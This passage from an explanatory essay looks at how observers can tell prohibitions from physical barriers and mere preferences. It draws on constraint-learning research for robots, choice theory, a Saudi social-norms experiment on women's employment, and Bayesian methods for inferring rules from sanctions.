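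Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour generalised this into a result about when a learned reward carries over. They considered every small change in the dynamics (how the world responds to each act) and every possible setting of the caps. Under their conditions, a learned reward is sure to give the right behaviour after all these changes only if it equals the true reward, apart from a constant added to every score. If the analyst places no restriction on the reward, and there is more than one situation, demonstrations from a single environment can't identify the reward that precisely. They can if the analyst is able to restrict the reward in advance to a family in which no difference between two rewards could be mistaken for a safety cost or for one of the bonuses that cancel out. As in the three-route example, the analyst uses a prior assumption about rewards to separate them from constraints.

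Unlike a cap, a complete ban cannot be reproduced exactly by any finite penalty, because the maximum entropy formula gives every open option some probability. In the three-route example, a reward of −5 still gives each walker about a 1 in 1,250 chance of taking route A. But a low enough reward will fit any finite number of walks, as with distaste for wet grass.

### Where failure has become inevitable

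A program that correctly detects a constraint may still put it in the wrong place. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learned constraint includes both the failure itself and the situations in which the demonstrator could no longer avoid it.

In one example, a driver crosses a forest without hitting a tree. The driver's only rule is to avoid the tree. But a fast car two metres from the trunk will hit it whatever the driver does, so a driver who never hits trees never gets into that situation. Control engineers call the set of all situations in which a failure has become unavoidable the backward reachable tube of that failure.

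A driver who always avoids the tree must also avoid every position from which a collision is inevitable. A driver who avoids all those positions also avoids the tree, since they include any in contact with it. The two rules lead to the same driving, so safe demonstrations can't show which one the driver has in mind. Qadri and colleagues also prove that a perfect learning program would mark the whole tube, provided the demonstrators visit every safe position at least occasionally.

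The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. In a simulation, Qadri and colleagues compared an agile vehicle with a sluggish one, whose speed and steering controls had less than half the range. Each had to get past a round obstacle on about 200 tasks with different starting points and goals. The researchers calculated each vehicle's true tube and then ran a constraint-learning program on the demonstrations. For both vehicles, the learned constraint roughly matched the tube. The agile vehicle's tube was hardly bigger than the obstacle. The researchers think earlier studies gave the impression that such programs recover the obstacle itself because those studies commonly used agile systems.

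A constraint learned from one vehicle can therefore make another too cautious. An agile vehicle that uses a sluggish one's constraint stays out of places it could easily have escaped from. A sluggish vehicle is also too cautious when it uses a moderately agile one's constraint, because it has to avoid that vehicle's whole danger zone instead of just the obstacle, and it needs an extra margin to do so. The constraint transfers well only if it comes from a vehicle so agile that its danger zone is no larger than the obstacle.

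Rules of human conduct could produce the same distortion. People who have given up alcohol might never enter pubs because they know that an evening there would end in a relapse. Their rule is against drinking, but a program that learned constraints from their behaviour would infer a rule against entering pubs. That rule would needlessly exclude anybody who could go in and just order a lemonade. The inferred prohibition would partly reflect the demonstrators' inability to spend an evening in a pub without drinking.

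Qadri and colleagues suggest that future work collect demonstrations from vehicles with different abilities, learn a constraint from each vehicle, and keep only the situations that appear in every constraint. This should remove situations that a vehicle avoids only because it manoeuvres poorly. The remaining situations could still reflect either a wall or a ban, because both would appear in every vehicle's constraint.

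### Methods from 2026

Recent programs need fewer unsafe examples and can learn from a wider range of people. Three methods from 2026 rest on different assumptions, but none distinguishes prohibited actions from infeasible ones.

The most direct approach is to generate paths that would have brought more reward than the ones people took. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) does this without any examples of violations. Its program first learns from safe demonstrations how a robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, varies the controls at random and calculates where each variation would have led. If a variation would have brought more reward than the expert received, including an estimate of later reward, the program uses it as an example of infeasible behavior.

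Zhang and colleagues assume a known reward and prove that this inference is valid if the expert did the best thing possible within the constraints and the program has an exact model of the robot's movements and of the value of what follows. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, but an approximation seems to be good enough for robots. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the marked and the true unsafe regions averaged 71% of the total area the two covered, compared with 43% for the main rival method, which also had access to data that could include violations. On five simulated walking and running robots, the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than that rival.

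One set of tests used a learned reward in place of the known one. But the learned reward was trained on the true reward rather than inferred from behaviour, so these tests don't show how well the method would work if nobody knew the reward.

The robots in these experiments could physically break the limits, so the researchers could count violations. Two of the limits were caps on forward speed. These limits are prohibitions by the definitions used here, but the program classes every breach as infeasible, and its calculation would be the same if the limits were walls.

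When the expert is a person, the weak point of this method is its assumption that the expert did the best thing possible. Before the porter told anyone about the bridge behind the hedge, a program that knew the map and generated higher-reward routes would have found the bridge and wrongly inferred that it was off limits.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer constraints without a known reward by comparing people who want different things. If people with opposite preferences all avoid the same place, their preferences are less likely to be the reason. The program sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, learns a separate reward function for each group, and adds a constraint shared by all groups if it makes the full set of demonstrations sufficiently more probable.

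Shah and colleagues tested their program on a six-by-six grid of grass, rock, water and ordinary ground. They gave it ten demonstrations from a simulated walker that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rock. Neither walker could enter the water. The program correctly marked the water tiles as impassable, but it also marked several passable tiles that neither walker had happened to visit. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the program will classify tiles that people merely dislike as impassable.

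It isn't clear how much the comparison between tastes contributed. Both simulated walkers had a negative reward for water, so they would have tended to avoid it even if they could have gone in. When the program treated all the demonstrations as coming from one group, it found 93.5% of the forbidden tiles on average over 50 runs, compared with 95.5% when it used two groups.

Suppose that, in the three-route example, a second group of ten walkers enjoys the view from the road, so that routes A, B and C are worth 4, 0 and 3 to them, and that all ten take C. If A is off limits, the probability of both groups' choices together is 0.173. If A is open but both groups rate it at −5, the probability is 0.171. The second group adds almost nothing to the evidence about A, but it shows that C is open, although the first group ignored C and a strict threshold would have put it off limits. Differences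 in taste can therefore show that an option is open when one group has no use for it. They don't help much with an option that nobody takes, because people who disagree about views may still share a dislike, such as of getting their shoes wet.

Differences in what people are allowed or able to do would be more useful for telling bans from barriers. If the gardener crosses the lawn every morning in ordinary boots, a ditch can't be what keeps equally fit students off, though a ban that exempts gardeners could be. If only pole-vaulters cross, a ditch is more likely than a ban. Shah and colleagues can't use such differences, because they assume the same constraints apply to everyone. When they introduce the idea with the example of city traffic, they put "physical and legal constraints" in a single category. The programmer also has to specify the number of groups, which is hard to know for a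 real population.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe a program that learns to act safely without trying to infer the constraints. It observes the reward for the task and estimates how likely each situation is to belong with those in the demonstrations. It treats unfamiliar situations as possibly unsafe and limits the value it assigns them, based on the most similar familiar situation, so a high reward alone is less likely to lead it into them. It also learns which actions lead back to familiar situations, which makes it less cautious than a program that rejects a whole sequence of actions because of one unfamiliar step.

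This may be enough for a robot that only has to stay out of trouble, since it can avoid unfamiliar ground without knowing whether there is a ditch or a rule against crossing. The difference matters when the robot's owner wants it to cross, because it then needs either a bridge over the ditch or permission to cross.

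## Evidence from what people do when circumstances change

A robot's owner who doesn't know whether people need a bridge or a permit to cross the lawn could provide one of them and see whether anybody crosses. The newcomer watching from the bench could learn more from one such change than from another year of counting crossings.

### Three changes to one lawn

Suppose that the university can repeal any ban, bridge any ditch or pay people to cross, and that everyone hears of the change and believes it.

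| Change | If only distaste keeps walkers off | If only a ditch does | If only a ban does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the reward: pay people to cross | They cross if the payment is large enough | Nobody crosses | They cross only if the payment outweighs their reason for obeying |
| Supply the means: build a bridge | Nobody crosses | They cross | Nobody crosses |
| Lift the rule: repeal the ban | Nobody crosses | Nobody crosses | They cross |

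Offering payment is the least informative of these changes. If one walker dislikes wet grass as much as losing 12, and another treats the fine for crossing as a price of 12, both will start crossing at about the same payment, so the newcomer can't tell them apart by offering money. Repealing the ban will distinguish them, because it affects only the walker who fears the fine. If nobody crosses for any payment, a ditch may make crossing impossible, or people may be following a rule that they refuse to weigh against money.

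The university's announcement that it has lifted a ban may also give the idea of the shortcut to somebody who had never thought of it. If that person then crosses the lawn, the newcomer would wrongly conclude that the ban had kept them off. The university could check for this by first putting up a notice about the lawn's history, which would draw attention to the grass without changing what anyone may do there. If people start crossing after seeing only that notice, they had probably overlooked the shortcut.

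### Why one change may do nothing

If two or three of these causes keep people off the lawn, the university could separately try paying people to use it, building a bridge and repealing the ban, and the lawn would stay empty each time because at least one other cause would remain.

A study would show more if it changed two of the three conditions at once and left the third as it was. The next table assumes a payment large enough to overcome the distaste but not to tempt anyone to break the ban.

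| What keeps the walker off | Payment and bridge, ban stays | Payment and repeal, ditch stays | Bridge and repeal, no payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distaste | Crosses | Crosses | Stays off |
| Ditch | Crosses | Stays off | Crosses |
| Ban | Stays off | Crosses | Crosses |
| Distaste and ditch | Crosses | Stays off | Stays off |
| Distaste and ban | Stays off | Crosses | Stays off |
| Ditch and ban | Stays off | Stays off | Crosses |
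| All three | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off |

If a walker has the money and the bridge and still goes round, the ban must be holding that walker back, whether or not anything else was doing so before. The same reasoning works for the other two columns. No two rows have the same pattern, so three trials would be enough to show which of the three explanations apply to any walker.

The university would be dealing with a crowd, whose members may have different reasons for not crossing. Suppose it has several similar lawns, each with a ditch, a ban and 1,000 walkers. Where it only builds a bridge, 100 people cross. Where it only repeals the ban, 150 cross. Where it does both, 600 cross. Those 600 include the 100 whom only the ditch had stopped and the 150 whom only the ban had stopped, so both had stopped the other 600 − 100 − 150 = 350. At most 400 of the 1,000 walkers stay off because they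 dislike grass, though someone who saw only the single changes might add up the 250 crossers and put the number at 750.

The separate lawns matter because, if the university made its changes one after another on the same lawn, some walkers would come to the later trials with new habits formed during the earlier ones.

### The last apple

An observer can also keep rewards and rules the same and change the other available options. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) gives the best-known example, a polite dinner guest who wants the last apple in the basket but leaves it, and who would have taken one if there had been two.

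These two choices break a condition called contraction consistency, which says that someone who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it when other options are removed. Similarly, the tallest pupil in a school must also be the tallest in their class. If one apple is the best of three options (that apple, another apple or nothing), it must still be better than nothing when the other apple is gone. A guest who simply picks the highest-ranked option can't take the apple in one case and leave it in the other.

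An observer who saw only that a guest left the last apple in the basket could explain it by dislike, a rule, or an inability to reach the apple. But when there are two apples, the guest takes one, so the guest likes apples well enough and can reach them. The reason for leaving the lone apple must then apply only to the last one, and is most likely a rule of politeness.

A guest who leaves the last apple may be following a rule of politeness, or may suspect that something is wrong with the apple. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. This also violates contraction consistency, but no rule against tea is involved. The person stays at home because of what the offer of cocaine suggests about the host. Similarly, the guest may wonder why everybody else at the table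 left the last apple, and whether perhaps they saw a bruise. One could check by leaving the guest alone with the basket after the others have gone home. Politeness would then matter much less, but a suspicion about the apple would be just as strong.

Sen was writing about the theory of choice, and he argued that nobody can judge whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. For example, the polite guest's choices are consistent once we take manners into account.

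### Writing the rule into the theory

Economists usually infer preferences by assuming that whatever a person takes is at least as good, to them, as everything they leave. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, adapt this method to people who follow rules. They describe a rule as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option forbidden on that menu. The polite guest's list has one pair, which forbids the apple on the menu "one apple or nothing". The guest rules out whatever is forbidden and takes the best of the rest. The choice is therefore evidence only that the option taken is at least as good, to the guest, as the others the rule allowed, so leaving the last apple is no evidence of disliking apples.

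Even after the rule is specified, the guest's choices can contradict the theory. Suppose the guest takes the red apple from a bowl with one red and one green apple, but takes nothing from a bowl with one red and one yellow. The rule about last apples doesn't apply to either bowl, because each holds two. No fixed ranking puts taking the red apple both above and below taking nothing, so either the guest's tastes have changed or the rule is a different one.

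But Bossert and Suzumura take the rule as given and require only that it allow at least one option on every menu. An observer who can write the rule after seeing the choices can explain any set of choices by forbidding every option the person didn't take from each menu.

Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, uses their theory to define the set of all rules that could make a person's choices rational, and works out when only one rule can. In Sen's example, the rule can't forbid anything the guest did. With one apple left, it may or may not forbid taking the apple. With two left, it may forbid taking nothing, taking the other apple, both or neither. That gives 2 × 4 = 8 possible rules, and six of them could make both choices rational.

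Four of the six forbid taking the last apple. The other two allow it but forbid taking nothing when there are two apples, as might happen in a house where refusing fruit offends the cook. Under those rules, the guest dislikes apples, leaves the last one by choice, and eats one of the two out of duty. So even if the observer is sure that a rule explains the reversal, the rule could be against either taking or refusing.

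### Rules that leave no trace in choices

The apple test works because the rule against taking the last apple depends on what else is in the basket, but most serious prohibitions don't depend on the alternatives. A guest who believes it is wrong to eat any fruit from that orchard will take nothing whether the basket holds one apple or twenty, and so will a guest who can't stand apples. In Bossert and Suzumura's framework, forbidding an option on every menu leads to the same choices as ranking it below everything else, as long as there is always an alternative. Taking the option off every menu, as a ditch does, also leads to the same choices.

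The test can fail to detect even a rule with exceptions. Suppose the university's rule is to keep off the grass unless the path is closed. Walkers who obey it take the path when it is open and cross the lawn when it is closed, so as not to miss their lectures. Someone who follows no rule, but likes the path best, the grass second and missing a lecture least, will do the same. Many moral rules make exceptions for necessity, so a person who obeys one can look like someone with ordinary preferences.

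Another explanation of the apple reversal needs no rule. It treats "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options, of which the guest dislikes the first and likes the second. Contraction consistency then holds again, but only because it no longer applies to anything. If every option's description includes the menu, no option appears on two menus, so no two choices can be inconsistent.

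In 1991, the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting this by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in politeness would presumably qualify, but a difference in the day of the week would not. To apply the limit, though, the observer has to decide what it is rational to care about, and choices alone can't settle that. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends free redescription and accepts that any behaviour will then fit the theory, since one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way.

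A more practical answer is to redescribe options using the same short list of properties in every situation. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes a guest called Polite Pauline, who considers only how big a fruit is and whether it is the last of its kind. She puts manners first, so when offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes a small apple. An observer who learns this from her choices among apples and bananas can predict what she will do with pears. That prediction can be wrong, so the test is informative again.

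The prediction is only as accurate as the list. Dietrich and List also describe Weak-willed William, who chooses just as Pauline does unless the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit, in which case he takes the biggest item he can see. Someone who had only watched him choose from baskets without one could not have predicted this. In another of their examples, a voter chooses among candidates who are all either young or experienced, never both, so the voter's choices can't show whether age or experience matters. Similarly, if every lawn that students avoided were both wet and banned, their behavior couldn't show whether the wetness or the ban kept them off.

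The method also does not show that Pauline follows a rule in Hart's sense and would criticise somebody else for taking the last apple. She may just enjoy seeming polite. Her choices show that she is less inclined to take a fruit when it is the last one in the basket, but the observer has to find out why in some other way.

### Telling Saudi men what their neighbours think

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) changed only what people in Saudi Arabia believed about a rule, without changing their options. Fewer than 15% of Saudi women aged 15 and over had jobs in 2017, and far fewer worked outside the home, where other people could see them. By custom, a husband usually makes the final decision about whether his wife works. The researchers suspected that many husbands had no objection themselves but thought that other men did.

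Researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, all with at least some college education, and invited them to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in the room would agree, with a gift card for the best guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

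The researchers then showed a random half of the men a chart of how their own group had answered. Afterward, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by phone and asked what had happened since.

| Outcome | Men who saw no chart | Men who saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
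| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Later: wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Later: wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Later: wife had a job outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Later: would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Later: share of neighbours he thought would agree | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in employment, where the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The chart seems to have worked by correcting men who had underestimated support. Among men who had not overestimated support, sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. Among those who had overestimated it, sign-ups went from 30.9% to 28.2%, which could easily be chance. However, the difference in the chart's effect between the two groups is not statistically significant when tested directly.

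The chart came with no new jobs, payments or changes in the law. The men were randomly assigned to see it or not, so the two halves should otherwise have been alike. About nine in a hundred men therefore signed up because of the chart and would otherwise have taken the gift card. A lack of interest or means can't fully explain why men like these had been holding back, because they had both on the day. They had been following or fearing a social norm that most of the people around them didn't support.

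The result also helps to distinguish a social norm from a fashion. The men learned from the chart what their neighbours thought but not what they did, so anyone who only wanted to copy other people's behaviour should have ignored it.

There are three other ways to read the result, and Bursztyn and colleagues looked into each of them. Men who learned that others approved might have concluded that more firms must be hiring women, in which case the obstacle would have been a belief about feasibility. But the chart hardly changed their estimates of how many firms had workplaces suitable for women. Or it might have persuaded men who had been against women working. The effect was just as large when the researchers counted only men who had been in favour from the start. (Among the 65 opponents, sign-ups also seemed to rise, but the group is too small to say.)

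The men might also have lied about their views. To check, the researchers ran a national survey of about 1,500 young married men, in which half gave their opinion outright and half only said how many statements on a list they agreed with. This count didn't reveal what any one man thought about women's work, but the researchers could estimate overall support by comparing the average counts for lists with and without the statement about women's work. The estimate was 80%, compared with 82% among the men asked directly.

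The experiment doesn't explain why 68% of the men who saw the chart still preferred five dollars. Some of their wives may not have wanted a different job, since 65% of the men said at the outset that their wives were employed, and most of that work turned out to be from home. Other couples may have lacked childcare or transport, or worried more about a disapproving father than about the neighbours. Any of these reasons would still have stopped a couple after the chart eased their worry about the neighbours, so the norm may have discouraged more couples than the nine in a hundred for whom it was the last obstacle.

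The men were also deciding for their wives. A separate experiment with around 300 women comes closer to the women's own choices, and it resembles the trial with a payment and a bridge. A survey company was hiring women for a day of interviewing, either by phone from home or face to face in shopping malls for 20% more pay, with transport costs covered. So every woman had a job on offer, a way to get there and a financial reason to go. In the group that heard nothing further, 18% chose the malls. The company told the other women that 82% of young married men in the national survey supported women working outside the home, and about 33% of these women chose the malls. The share who turned up at the malls was 15% in the first group and about 26% in the second.

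Even with pay and transport in place, women's beliefs about men's opinions made a large difference. But two thirds of the informed women stayed at home. They may have preferred to, been unable to leave the house that day, or had a man in their own family who belonged to the other 18%.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women's employment. It finds markedly different patterns on questions about how a woman's job affects her family. Correcting a belief about whether women may work would therefore not necessarily correct a belief about whether mothers should.

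### Learning rewards from many mazes

The Saudi researchers could change only one belief, and only once. Amin and Singh asked how much an experimenter could learn by placing the same agent in a series of carefully chosen environments.

They illustrate the idea with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest way to square x. Square x may be the only one it finds rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and choose a route past y when several routes to x tie for shortest. The agent's behaviour in this maze fits both explanations, but the experimenter can move the walls. If the agent then heads for y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, y must be rewarding, and the distances show roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

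For an all-powerful experimenter, who can make any act lead to any situation, Amin and Singh give a complete procedure:

1. Arrange all the situations in pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other one. Keep the situation it prefers from each pair and repeat until one is left, which is the best. Find the worst in the same way.
2. In every other situation, let the agent choose between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst situation with probability α and to the best one otherwise.
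3. If it gambles, raise α, and if it stays, lower α, halving the range of possible values each time.
4. When the agent is nearly indifferent, record the value of that situation as 1 − α, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1.

A single environment can include a test for every situation, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. For 100 situations and an accuracy of 0.01, finding the best situation, finding the worst and narrowing down α take seven environments each, or 21 in total. A million situations would take 47 at the same accuracy.

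Real experimenters have less power to change circumstances. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only put up walls on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Amin and Singh tried many ways of inferring these rewards from behaviour in a single maze, and even the best was wrong by more than 5 on its worst square. They propose instead picking each new maze to maximise the number of candidate reward functions it is sure to eliminate, and prove that this needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

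Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experiments are run. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what the agent does. Amin and Singh consider this ambiguity harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. Experiments also cannot rule out the possibility that every reward is zero, so they require their procedure to be right only about agents that want something.

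A prohibition causes more trouble. Suppose one of the situations is being in a forbidden room, and a person will not risk entering it at any odds. The procedure identifies the room as the worst situation. In step 2 the person turns down every gamble, since each includes some chance of ending up in the room. So α falls towards 0 everywhere, and every other situation gets a value close to 1. The resulting map shows one terrible situation and 99 that look equally good, although the person may have strong preferences among them.

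A very large but finite dislike has the same effect at first. If ordinary situations are worth between 0 and 10 and the room is worth −1,000,000, the ordinary ones all lie within the top hundred-thousandth of the scale, and differences between them would begin to show only after about 17 halvings. If they still don't show, the person may refuse the room absolutely or may dislike it even more than that. As with the thousand walkers and their distaste for wet grass, more experiments can only raise the minimum strength the dislike must have.

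Amin and Singh's experimenter changes the consequences of each act but never the rules. An experimenter would have to lift the ban to find out whether people avoid the room because it is forbidden or only because it is horrible.

### Where changing the circumstances fails

Nobody can run the experiment for the acts that matter most. A researcher may not offer people money to poison a well, or suspend the law against it to see who does it. Amin and Singh's procedure has the same drawback when the agent is a person, because its gambles only work if the worst outcome is a real possibility. Researchers can study milder acts instead, but someone who would break a rule about grass for fifty pounds may refuse any sum when lives are at stake. They can also wait for governments to change the law, or for wars or disasters to change what is possible, but those events alter many things at once, as the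 outside help that reached the Clear Fork Valley did.

Offering a reward can also change what an act means, and so can imposing a fine. A student who hears that a stranger will pay £50 to anyone who crosses the lawn may suspect a prank, or wonder whether something is wrong with the grass. Another, who would gladly run across to help somebody, may find it demeaning to do it for cash. If neither crosses, the newcomer has learned that they won't cross *for money from a stranger*, which is a different option from simply crossing. This is the redescription problem again, except that here the new description is correct and the experimenter made it necessary.

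A rule can keep affecting what people do after it is lifted. Saudi law required a woman to have a male guardian's permission to take a job until 2011, and according to Bursztyn and colleagues, many firms were still asking for it years later. The number of women working in 2012 would therefore have been a poor measure of how many the old law had kept from working. Social pressure can also persist after the law changes. The American Economic Association's *Gender roles and misperceptions* (2020) notes that many young Saudi women were eager to use new freedoms such as driving, which the country had allowed them since 2018, but still faced strong pressure to conform to traditional norms.

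Driving also takes practice. When the ban ended, driving was no longer forbidden to a woman who had never learned because of it, but it was infeasible until she had taken lessons. An observer who saw few women driving in the first month might think the others were uninterested. Early counts can also overstate interest, if people try something once because it is new.

Besides waiting and comparing generations, it helps to restore whatever else the rule took away, such as the chance to learn a skill. If a city repeals a ban on women driving and offers free lessons at the same time, and women still don't drive a few years later, disinterest is a much better explanation than it was on the day of the repeal, although an unwritten rule at home could have the same result.

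## Evidence from punishment and its absence

The newcomer can also learn something without any change to the lawn, by seeing how people react when somebody crosses it. If a student cuts across and a passer-by shouts at them to get off the grass, the crossing proves that no ditch was stopping that student. Distaste doesn't explain the shout, because people who avoid the grass to keep their own shoes dry have little reason to mind if someone else's get wet. A rule against crossing explains it easily, which is why Hart treated criticism as the mark of a rule. Computer scientists have used the same idea to write programs that learn a community's rules by observing whom it punishes.

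### Finding the act behind the rebuke

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) describes a way for an observer to work out what a punishment was for. In a simulated park, software agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few punish others by shouting or shaking their heads. The observing agent recognises these signals as disapproval but doesn't know the park's rules.

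Whenever the observer sees a sanction, it looks up the last few things the punished agent did. It calculates how often each act or sequence of acts came before a sanction, and keeps those whose frequency is above a chosen threshold as candidate prohibitions. In the paper's example, the observer has seen ten sanctions and looks at the three acts before each.

| What the punished agent had done | Share of the ten sanctions |
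|---|---|
| Eaten | 100% |
| Littered | 100% |
| Eaten, then littered | 100% |
| Littered, then eaten | 50% |
| Moved | 40% |

Agents eat before they have anything to drop, so eating looks as suspicious as littering, and no threshold can separate the two. Counting how often agents ate without anyone objecting would help, but the method uses only what happened before sanctions. The observer instead relies on testimony for the last step, asking a nearby agent whether each candidate is a rule. In one simulation of 100 agents, four of whom punished littering, every agent had identified the rule by round 7 if they could ask anyone who knew it, and by round 91 if they could ask only the punishers.

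The method also needs sanctions that are quick and visible. It would miss a speeding ticket that arrives two days later, or a neighbour who says nothing but thinks less of the offender.

### How much one rebuke is worth

People sometimes ignore violations, and sometimes rebuke others for reasons unrelated to any rule. The method in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) allows for both. It tracks the odds of each candidate rule against the hypothesis that there are no rules. After each new observation, it multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the observation is if the rule exists than if there are no rules.

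The strength of a rebuke depends on three probabilities. Somebody sees a given violation with probability p_obs, and responds to a violation they have seen with probability p_sanc. There is also a small probability, p_pun, that someone punishes a person at any given moment for a reason unconnected with any rule. If the rule exists, the chance that a violation draws a rebuke is

p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc

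If there is no rule, the chance is just p_pun.

Suppose that on the lawn p_pun is 0.02 and p_obs × p_sanc is 0.3. A crossing then draws a rebuke with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.314 if there is a rule, and 0.02 if there isn't, so one rebuke multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.314/0.02, or about 16. The probability that nobody objects to a crossing is 0.686 with a rule and 0.98 without one, so a crossing that draws no rebuke multiplies the odds by 0.7.

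| What the newcomer sees, starting from even odds | Odds of a rule | Probability of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 walkers go round and nobody crosses | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One crossing, with a rebuke | 15.7 to 1 | 94% |
| One crossing with a rebuke, four without | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
| One crossing with a rebuke, eight without | 0.9 to 1 | 48% |
| Two crossings with a rebuke, eight without | 14 to 1 | 93% |
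| Ten crossings, all without a rebuke | 0.03 to 1 | 3% |

It takes about eight crossings that draw no comment to offset the evidence from one rebuke, because most crossings would draw no comment even if there were a rule. The 1,000 walkers in the top row don't change the odds that a rule exists, because they did nothing that would have broken it.

These figures depend on how watchful the community is. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set p_pun to 0.01 and both p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99. With those values, a rebuke multiplies the odds of a prohibition by 98 and a single unpunished violation divides them by about 50, so the reaction to one crossing would nearly settle whether crossing is prohibited.

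### Adding the routes people pass up

The method also multiplies the odds by a factor for the routes people choose. To calculate this factor, it assumes that the observer knows where each person is going and all the plans that would get them there. People who comply with a rule choose among the plans that don't break it, while everyone else chooses among all of them.

Suppose walkers like the path and the lawn equally, and 99% would obey a rule against crossing the lawn. Without a rule, a walker takes the path with probability 0.5. With one, the probability is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. Each walker who takes the path therefore multiplies the odds of a rule by 1.99, and ten of them multiply it by about 970. A crossing multiplies the odds by 0.005/0.5, or 0.01. Where nearly everyone would obey a rule, a crossing is therefore almost exactly enough evidence against it to cancel a rebuke that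 multiplies the odds by 98.

Unlike the evidence from rebukes, this factor has the same weakness as constraint inference. An observer who doesn't know about a ditch or wet grass will double the odds of a ban with every walker and soon be certain of it. The formula can give unpopular plans a lower weight, but Cranefield and colleagues weighted all plans equally.

They tested the method on simulated journeys through a network of 35 places. The learner evaluated 1,932 candidate rules, such as "never visit this place", seven of which were real. It then planned its own journeys to comply with the candidates with the highest odds. Precision in the table is the share of its journeys that broke no real rule, and recall is the share of permitted journeys it would make. Both figures are averages after 20 observations.

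| Method | Precision and recall, 1% violations | Precision and recall, 30% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian odds | 65% and 96% | 67% and 85% |
| Mining the events before sanctions | 45% and 5% | 5% and 1% |
| Noting which places travellers avoid or always visit | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

The two older methods led the learner to treat nearly every permitted journey as forbidden. The comparison may favor the new method, because the researchers wrote the real rules in the logical language it uses. Even with the new method, the learner broke a real rule on about a third of its journeys.

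The learner also needs a complete list of candidate rules in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate rules of any length, and searches it at random, favouring rules that are simple and rules that fit the observations. In a simulation of a robot arm sorting blocks, the search found a rule with an exception, or an equivalent rule, as long as the robot ignored the rule no more than a quarter of the time. When the robot ignored it more often, "no rule" was sometimes the better explanation.

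### How people read a rebuke

People seem to adjust their beliefs about rules in the same directions. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a restaurant meal and leaves the tray on the table, although there is a tray return. Casey, who has been watching, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy either asks Avery to pick it up or doesn't.

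Participants thought a rule was less likely to exist after Bailey left the tray or Avery dropped the paper. They thought it more likely again if the onlooker then objected. They also took the objection as a sign that the onlooker personally wanted the tray returned or the paper picked up.

Tan and Ong compared three models of the theory of rules behind these judgments. In the full model, a rule affects what people do both directly and by changing what they want. In the separate-causes model, it affects actions but not wants. In the wants-only model, it affects actions only by changing wants. They also tested versions that left out either rules or desires. They set each model's probabilities using some participants' estimates of how likely people were to want or do things with and without a rule. They then compared the models' results with the judgments of about 50 other participants per story.

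| Model | Correlation with people's judgments, tray | Correlation, litter |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Separate causes | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Wants only | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| No rules | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| No desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the full model, which has the highest average. The litter story supports it, but in the tray story it did worse than both of its rivals and no better than a model without rules. The separate estimates are better evidence for it. Participants thought a rule would make people more likely to want to return their trays, and also more likely to return them whether they wanted to or not.

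Many participants were already sure that these familiar rules existed, so an objection could do little to convince them further. Tan and Ong suggest using unfamiliar settings, where people have no idea what the rules might be.

### Learning rules without any rebukes

Learners would not need rebukes if they could safely assume that everyone around them follows the same rules. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) make this assumption. They live in a simulated orchard beside a river that gets dirty, and nobody punishes anyone. When an agent acts against its own interest, a learner takes this as evidence of a rule.

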